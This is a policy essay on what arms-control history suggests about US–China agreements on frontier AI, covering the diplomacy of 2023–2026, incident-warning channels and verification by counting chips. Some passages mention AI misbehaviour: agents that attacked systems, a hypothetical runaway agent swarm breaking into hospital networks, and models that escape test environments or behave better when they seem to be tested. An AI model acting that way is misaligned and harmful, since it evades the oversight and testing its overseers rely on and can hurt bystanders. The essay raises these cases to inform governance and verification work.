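In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that he overruled the Pentagon, which had insisted that it needed them to match the Soviet Union. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1972, with journalists watching, and the government converted the facilities to other work, including cancer research. The United States gave up little militarily, because germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and it could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Washington also had a selfish reason to discourage germ weapons, because a poor country could build them far more cheaply than nuclear ones.

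Moscow seemed to follow when it dropped its opposition to a British-proposed treaty in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. But Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had also approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which grew to 40 or 50 sites, many of them under civilian cover.

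American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme was thin and often unreliable during the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The programme's full scale emerged only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Even then the Kremlin rebuffed American and British protests, while its leaders debated the cover-up among themselves, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

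It is unclear whether American restraint caused the Soviet expansion, though the case looks like a perfect example of exploited restraint. The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and had run alongside the American one for decades. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists six factors behind the expansion. One was that leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and found that warning of an American military threat was the best way to get it. The others were the existing programme, a civilian industry that could serve as cover, the armed forces' desire for Western technology, the weapons' expected value in a war with the United States or China, and the good chance of keeping the work secret. All six could have applied even if Nixon had kept his weapons, though the treaty made secrecy far more valuable.

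Many Soviet officials also seem not to have believed that the United States had stopped. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that American work continued, and that the Soviet Union appears to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because of this false belief. American agencies had encouraged the mistake. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a covert programme had survived. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

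Nobody knows how much this mattered. Leitenberg notes that Soviet leadership documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. Zilinskas also quotes Brezhnev telling colleagues in 1971 that they would "string along with the capitalists for a while" and continue massive military programmes, which is fairly close to what American critics of restraint fear today.

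The cheating gave Moscow little usable advantage. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents with delivery systems and could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order. But its bombers could not have delivered them anywhere in the continental United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. The weapons might have been devastating in a European war, since NATO was poorly prepared for them. Such a war would probably have turned nuclear, though, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners mostly imagined using germs against the survivors of a nuclear exchange. The weapons could not deter anyone in peacetime because Moscow had to deny that they existed.

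### Nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests. It had just finished a large series and the United States was about to start one, so the halt put Moscow at little disadvantage at first. The National Security Archive says it still put Washington under great political pressure. The Soviets resumed testing that autumn because the Americans and British had kept testing, but from November all three countries stopped while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

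Time reported in 1959 that the halt in nuclear testing seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout, and that President Eisenhower extended it over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. In talks in early 1960, Moscow rejected an American plan for a ban in stages, and the West rejected a Soviet call for a voluntary moratorium without adequate means of detection, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion in history.

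Many Americans remember the Soviet return to nuclear testing as a betrayal. The Soviets had prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating, and Kennedy complained that they could "prepare in secret, and then test at will". But neither side had signed anything, and Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice. Khrushchev said Western threats over Germany had forced him to resume (Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). This explanation was self-serving, though the Berlin crisis was real and East Germany had begun building the Wall less than three weeks earlier. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as an attempt at cooperation that partly succeeded and then failed, which seems fairer than either country's account.

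Instruments could detect a large test in the atmosphere, so the Soviet Union could not have secretly broken the moratorium with one. The preparations were much easier to hide, and they gave Moscow a head start. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. In a televised speech that March, Kennedy warned that further Soviet tests might endanger the American deterrent if the West did not test too, according to Footage Farm's *1962 Presidential Speech President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing*. The United States carried out nearly a hundred tests that year, and it still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The surprise gained Moscow some months of weapons research but did not change the balance of power.

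It also helped bring about a treaty. Public alarm over fallout from the new tests forced negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless others did, and by August the three countries had banned all but underground tests.

In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. President Reagan refused. His officials said that American weapons needed testing, that the Soviets had just completed a series of their own, and that nobody could verify a full ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and ended it in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

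The United States gained narrowly from Soviet restraint, because its laboratories collected test data for eighteen months while Soviet laboratories collected none. Any strategic advantage from that data is hard to identify. One project that depended on the tests, a missile-defence X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, never became a weapon.

The moratorium was partly propaganda, as American sceptics said. But in 1986 Gorbachev also let a private American group install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which earlier Soviet leaders would hardly have allowed. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. The two governments opened new talks on testing in late 1987 and soon allowed each other to measure explosions on site.

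Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991. This time Congress passed a US moratorium within a year, and the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. The Soviet offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Cold War was over and more American politicians doubted that the country needed the tests.

### Tactical nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to US tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and other ground-launched tactical weapons, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched the cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin repeated the promise for Russia in early 1992.

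Bush had good reasons to act alone. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that both the US and Soviet governments feared losing control of the nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet republics. An armed opposition group in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some. A treaty would have taken years, and the Cold War battles the US Army had kept its nuclear artillery for were no longer likely. So Bush gave up weapons of little remaining value and in return got a Soviet commitment to gather up weapons that frightened him.

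Moving this quickly left the terms imprecise. The two sides never exchanged full figures or let inspectors check the cuts, and they turned out to mean different things by "central storage". The Americans meant places far from the bases where the weapons might be used, while the Russians meant any depot run by a particular department of their defence ministry, which could be on a naval base. Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with verification, but Washington wasn't ready to negotiate one.

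Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 percent, but that percentage is hard to interpret without a starting figure. The best unofficial estimate is that the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 of these weapons in 1991, so about 5,000 would have remained by the early 2000s, including those awaiting dismantlement. In 2004 Russia stopped considering itself bound by the promises, but it apparently completed the reductions two or three years later. Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 weapons on the two sides, deeper cuts than any treaty has achieved.

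Russia still has far more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, by most estimates at least 1,000 to about 200. American critics point to this gap, and when the Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010, it asked the president to negotiate over it. But the Soviet Union was ahead by many more weapons in 1991. The gap is better evidence that informal promises leave a lot unsettled than that Bush's restraint created a Russian advantage.

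Later attempts to repeat the method did not go as well. In 2013 President Obama proposed cutting long-range warheads by about a third through parallel declarations, but Moscow refused unless the two countries also discussed missile defence and conventional weapons. In 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired. Russia called this a "unilateral gesture of goodwill", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). But Russia had suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023, so Washington would have had trouble checking that it was keeping to the limits. The United States never formally responded. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Washington said restraint between only two countries was no longer possible, according to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026). China's growing arsenal was a large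 part of the reason.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. American consumers began to avoid the sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all of them. Sprays had accounted for about half of American CFC use. The rivals were commercial, mainly chemical companies in Western Europe and Japan.

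A few countries, including Canada and Sweden, soon adopted similar bans. The European Community did much less. It asked for a 30 percent cut in the use of CFCs in sprays and capped production capacity at a level that left plenty of room for growth. Over the next several years the American share of world CFC production fell from nearly half to less than a third. Makers of spray cans lost little because they could switch to cheaper propellants, but the American companies that produced CFCs lost a large market that their European competitors kept.

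That loss eventually led American producers to support a global agreement. In the early 1980s they fought further rules at home. By 1986 scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, a lawsuit was pushing the government to regulate again, and the companies expected new American rules whatever other countries did. That September the industry's main lobby backed international limits, which would put its members under the same rules as their competitors instead of stricter ones. A year later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

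In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives American leadership much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. Other scholars think this common account makes the motives sound too noble. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont, the largest producer, supported the rules because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The historian Edward Parson doubts that DuPont had much of a head start and gives more weight to how the protocol itself pushed companies to develop alternatives. In both accounts, domestic rules gave a powerful industry a reason to want foreign ones, so the disagreement matters less for the question of who gains from going first.

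The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act alone on ozone. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if only the United States made the cuts required by the protocol, it would gain about $1.4 trillion over the long run, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. By that estimate, the cuts were worth making even if no other country followed.

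### When did restraint get an answer?

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for getting a rival to return concessions, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. A country announces a small concession in advance, invites the rival to respond, and carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the rival responds. The concession should be easy to see and too small to endanger the country. If the rival responds with a concession, the next one can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the country retaliates in proportion and then tries again.

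A common example is Kennedy's promise in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the months that followed "the Kennedy experiment", because each side answered several of the other's small gestures. Sceptics can reply that Kennedy risked little, since the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November, but Osgood recommended that first steps carry little risk.

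The cases differed in several ways that might explain the responses:

| First move | Could the first mover see what its rival did? | Value of what it gave up | How fast could it go back? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Hardly at all | Low | Slowly | A treaty, then secret expansion |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes, except for preparations and small underground tests | High | Within months | Joint halt for almost three years |
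| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Yes, mostly | High | Within weeks | None for years |
| US tactical weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low | Slowly, except for weapons in storage | Similar cuts within days |
| US spray-can ban, 1978 | Yes | No military value | Quickly | A few bans, then a global agreement after nine years |

Seeing a rival hold back did not guarantee that the other side would do the same. Reagan could see that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing, but he still refused to stop American tests. Being able to see what the rival was doing did limit the damage from cheating. The United States found out at once when the Soviet Union resumed tests in the atmosphere, but it took 20 years to learn the extent of the Soviet germ weapons programme. The 1991 cuts worked even though neither side could check the other's cuts well, because both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway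 and had little reason to cheat.

When the thing given up has little value, it is easier for one country to go first and for its rival to follow. Germ weapons were the exception, since the two militaries valued them differently. A shared danger helped most when it was vivid. Fallout, unsecured weapons in a collapsing country and the ozone hole over Antarctica each made delay look worse than acting. Gan adds, citing older research on cooperation, that rivals agree more easily when they are few and have a large common stake. This fits the two test bans reasonably well, but the ozone agreement worked with dozens of countries.

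Domestic politics may have mattered as much as anything the rival did. American weapons laboratories opposed a nuclear test ban for decades, and Soviet biologists kept the biological weapons programme growing partly for their own budgets. In the ozone case, by contrast, domestic rules gave the affected companies a reason to lobby for an agreement.

### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

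Frontier AI is easier to monitor than a germ laboratory but much harder to monitor than a nuclear test. A training run needs a large data centre, and each country can examine the other's released models. But a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers, just as Biopreparat, which ran the civilian half of the Soviet germ programme, looked like a drug company. Better methods of checking could make the two easier to tell apart. Until then, a violation of a pacing rule could stay hidden for a long time, though perhaps not for 20 years, since a company wants to sell what it has built.

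A pause in training is easy to reverse because the chips, staff and model weights would remain. This makes a pause safer to try than dismantling a weapon, but it also gives the rival less reason to trust it. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 showed that one side can use a pause to prepare. The lost months may also be harder to recover in AI. The United States could respond to the Soviet tests with a larger series because it was well ahead, but its lead in AI models is short.

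AI most clearly fails the condition on military value. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own planners doubted they needed, while leaders in Washington describe AI as the key to future power. A secret lead in AI would also be more usable than secret anthrax, because a government could steal files or disable networks in peacetime without admitting that it had the model. So the fact that the Soviet Union gained no advantage by cheating is only weak evidence that a pacing rule would be safe. Narrower guardrails meet the condition better, because neither military gains much from a public model that helps amateurs make pathogens, and neither has an obvious use for software that its own officers cannot switch off.

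The US and China share the danger, but it is not yet obvious enough to settle the argument over guardrails, because the attack by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and Trump dismisses the warnings. Governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer before scientists had proved what caused the hole, so an agreement on AI may not require certainty either. However, most of those governments at least agreed that the ozone problem deserved a treaty.

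American domestic politics now somewhat resembles the ozone case. California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that foreign competitors face only if they do business there, and several of the affected companies have asked for coordinated limits. If Congress adds a stricter law, those companies will have more reason to want China to match it. But CFC producers could sell substitutes, while an AI lab under a pacing rule has nothing comparable to sell in place of a better model. Chinese companies also have little freedom to lobby against their government's industrial strategy.

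Osgood's method starts with small, visible steps, so it suits light rules and limits on use better than pacing rules. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, which is close to what Osgood had in mind, although the promise came from a company rather than a government.

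## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington says the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions, but Beijing left this out of its published account. These political commitments are not legally binding, and none limits what a developer may build.

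### Talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, but they set no date or agenda. They did not announce a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, which press reports had predicted. Each government published its own summary instead of a joint text, so neither had agreed wording to hold the other to.

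White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Neither side announced a result, and the two delegations did not meet again before Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, and it is still the clearest limit on the use of AI that both have endorsed. Neither had to give up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement covers only the decision itself, so an AI system that misread radar data could still mislead the person deciding. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check what software the other's nuclear forces use.

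### Two summits with little on AI

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. Xi suggested AI as an area for cooperation, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) covered matters such as fentanyl, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies. The summit produced no known commitment on AI.

The US and China discussed an official AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, crediting the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

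Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Less than two weeks later, the two governments were discussing AI safety in New York.

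### The New York talks

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that another meeting might follow in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

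China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting was also about AI but had nothing to do with trade.

Putting AI into the trade talks, where Bessent and He's teams were already on their eighth round, gives it a place in meetings that both governments want to hold anyway. The Geneva talks never had that advantage. But finance and trade officials do not run cyber defences or armed forces, and would have to bring in people who do. A quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, and either side may be tempted to trade a safety promise for a concession on chips.

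On the morning of 24 September, just before the summit in Washington, Trump played down AI guardrails. In his post about leaving AI "exactly where it is", he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

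The gap Roytburg sees between Trump's public position and his officials' private diplomacy is narrower than it looks, because a dialogue and a warning channel leave AI development unchanged. At the meeting, Xi asked only for continued dialogue and joint efforts against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

### What the two governments published

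The White House released its account of the state visit late on Friday 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight Chinese items. The two governments described the dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical words, apart from the name of the technology, but their later statements have less in common.

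| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the White House says both sides agreed to use | "AI" |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange them | Not mentioned |
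| Military decisions, after the November summit | Humans should always be involved | Not mentioned, though Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

When reporters asked about the name, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The reply politely avoided adopting the term. The difference is harmless as long as both terms cover the same systems. But if Congress adopted a new definition that covered only the most advanced models, an American official might decide that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident", while the Chinese side would still expect a warning.

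The Chinese ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an autonomous drone fired on a ship, the memorandum might be more useful than the AI channel, because officers on both sides would need to talk within minutes.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

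### Testing methods and the November exchange

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

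An exchange like this would be the first cooperation between the two governments on what happens inside a laboratory before release. Evaluators could share some methods without giving away much, such as how they keep a model from escaping a test environment or how they notice that it behaves better when it seems to know it is being tested. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is harder to share, because the questions may reveal dangerous information and a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

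But Bessent was describing what he expected, and China had not listed testing among the subjects of the dialogue. On the day of the speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations about AI "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Exchanging testing methods was therefore probably still an American proposal.

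It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November the two governments had not announced a date, and no public account of a separate session seems to have appeared since. They may count the 19 November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But the two presidents also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss, so they are unlikely to have compared testing methods.

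### The understanding on military decisions

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a role for humans in military uses of AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
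- "No major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

The first version would rule out weapons that many armed forces have used for decades, such as ships' defensive guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically. The other two would allow these guns, unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so software could choose every target once an officer had given the order to begin. An army could comply with it without changing anything it does.

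China has not clearly confirmed any of the three. In the official Xinhua account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. Beijing may think the general phrase covers them, or Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials did not want to publish. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

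This understanding would cover much more than the one from Lima, but it is weaker until Beijing repeats it. If a Chinese commander let an automated system start a battle, Washington's only evidence that China had agreed not to do this would be a television interview with the US treasury secretary.

The next opportunity to settle the wording is the G20 summit in mid-December at Trump's golf club near Miami, where he and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Rubio thinks AI will come up there, but the two leaders will also need time to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which they extended by only two months in September. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the summit as a whole. Neither government has announced one so far.

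### How an incident warning would have to work

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel, or what either side must do after a warning. These gaps are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a swarm of AI agents run by an American company gets out of control on a winter afternoon and starts breaking into hospital networks in China. For the channel to help, several things would have to happen in order:

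1. **The company tells Washington.** It has to notice the problem first, and then report it quickly. Even California's shortest deadline is 24 hours, and no federal AI law requires a report at all. American officials might therefore learn about the attack from the news.

2. **Officials decide whether to warn Beijing.** They need a threshold that both countries have agreed on in advance. It could be, for example, any AI system that its developer cannot stop and that has entered a computer in the other country. Without a threshold, officials will argue about whether the incident is serious enough while the agents keep spreading.

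3. **Somebody in Beijing answers.** At 3 p.m. in Washington in winter it is 4 a.m. in Beijing, so the channel needs staff at all hours with the authority to wake a senior official.

4. **The message contains something useful.** The Chinese hospitals need to know what the agents are doing, which addresses the attack comes from and how to block it. The Chinese government also needs to know that no American agency ordered it.

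5. **Beijing believes the message.** A real attacker would call the attack an accident too. The list of addresses helps here, because Chinese engineers can check it against their own records, and an attacker who wanted to succeed would hardly tell them what to block.

6. **Both sides follow up.** The Americans report when they have shut the agents down, and the Chinese hold off on retaliation while they check. If nobody has agreed how long that wait should be, Chinese commanders may decide it is over before the Americans have finished.

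EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also worries about the missing criteria. He argues that without them and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists much the same needs: designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures.

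One model for the threshold is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. They had set up their hotline eight years earlier, so the missing rules for an AI channel could also come later. But a nuclear accident is much easier to define than an AI incident. Software malfunctions every day, and a threshold low enough to catch the early signs of a disaster would also catch many harmless faults.

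A warning system also depends on companies, since they run nearly all the models. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. In the example, the people who can stop the agents work for the company, and Chinese engineers might need to speak to them directly. Neither government has said whether it would allow that.

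### Why a government might not send one

A useful warning about a runaway AI system has to reveal what the system can do and perhaps which software flaw it exploits. The recipient could use that flaw for its own hacking before anyone repairs it. A warning is also an admission of fault, so the affected country might demand compensation, and a president who had called fears of AI a hoax would have to explain the warning at home. If the system belonged to an intelligence agency, the government might prefer to lie or say nothing.

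Officials also have a good reason to delay warning the other country, because early information about an accident is often wrong. A false alarm could cause panic there and make that country ignore the next warning, but waiting until the facts are certain could make the warning useless.

Governments would probably use the channel mostly to warn about incidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning does the sender 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. Silence does no harm if the other country never traces the incident, but 40 units if it does and concludes that the incident was a deliberate attack. Silence then does less expected harm unless the chance of that outcome is above 25 percent.

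Those warnings can still prevent a war, because a country usually notices an attack on its hospitals but may not know whether it is deliberate. The two governments could also increase the penalty for staying silent, for example by agreeing to treat a concealed incident as hostile. If the penalty rose from 40 to 100, a government would do better to send the warning whenever the chance of being traced was above 10 percent.

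After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days, and spoke only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI accident would release no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government might be tempted to stay silent for longer.

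Even a government that wants to send a warning may not get through. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained that calls on existing hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In two of these cases the main problem was probably that Beijing did not want to talk before its leaders had decided what to say. Better equipment will not fix that, but a message that needs no immediate reply might.

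### A first step, or talk that leaves the race alone?

Supporters of the September agreement think its modesty is a strength. Sun told Lim and Kok that a warning system requires the two countries only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects the substance to come once there is more trust, and thinks future meetings could take up harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees an effort to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents. Officials who have already met and know which desk handles a report will lose less time in a crisis.

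This argument is plausible, but it depends on the meetings continuing, and the record so far is poor. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva and New York talks, which involved different agencies under different American presidents, so few habits could have formed. Beijing has also cut off talks over other disputes. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. In Shenzhen, Xi again told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. An AI accident would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when Beijing would be most likely to suspend the dialogue.

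Sceptics mainly argue that none of this slows the race. Harjani regards the warning system as an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but asks whether anyone will use it well and expects that "little will change" in the competition. The American officials who negotiated the agreement do not claim that it will slow the race. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither government has promised to cap compute, delay a model or let anyone inspect a laboratory.

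The sceptics are right about the race, but an incident-reporting channel could still be useful even if it doesn't make the race itself safer. Its value depends on whether it works, which the two governments could test with little effort. They could publish the contact points, agree on a first list of reportable incidents and run an exercise with an invented accident. None of these steps would slow any laboratory, so if the governments have taken none of them a year from now, it will be hard to blame the fear of losing the race.

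## Could each side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

The United States and China could already check some promises about AI, such as a promise to publish safety reports or to keep a declared number of chips in a particular building. As of late 2026, neither could reliably check that the other had stopped training more capable models. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make this possible for data centres, but they are much less hopeful about weapons.

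Without good checks, two governments that both wanted a pause might still fail to agree on one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit its AI if it cannot trust others to do the same. Roussel and colleagues, whose model makes a moratorium look fairly attractive, also accept that a lack of verification could prevent one.

### What there is to check

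| Guardrail | What the other government would need to know | Could it find out in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or disclosure law | Whether the law passed and companies publish the reports | Yes, by reading them |
| Tests before release | Whether the developer tested the same model that it released, and did so honestly | Partly |
| Incident warnings | Whether the other side kept an incident quiet | Usually only if the incident comes to light anyway |
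| Cap on chips | How many chips exist and where they are | Yes at declared sites, less well elsewhere |
| Cap or pause on training | Whether anyone is training a banned model, at a declared site or a secret one | Not reliably |
| Human control of weapons | What the software in each weapon can do without an officer | Hardly at all |

A pause is hard to check because even a hundred clean inspections would not prove that no secret training run exists, although evidence of a single run would prove a violation.

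Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, their rating improves only from "very limited" to "limited". An army would have to show its rival how its weapons work, and it could change the software after the inspectors left.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with chips, because AI developers need them and inspectors can count them. Data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, are much easier to copy and hide. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification.

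Each government would first declare its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that these inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could also visit chip factories to check how many chips each one makes. But inspectors counting chips at declared sites would not find chips that a government left off its list.

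It would be hard to tell whether a list of declared chips was complete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that through 2025, smugglers brought chips into China equal in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Beijing may know more than outsiders about where these chips went, but declaring them would mean admitting to the smuggling, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty.

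Remote location checks would reduce the need for visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down the area. The method shows roughly where a chip is but not what it computes, which should make it easier for governments to accept. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in a secret data centre appear to be in a declared one. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to require better protection against tampering, whether engineers build it into new chips or add a second processor to existing ones.

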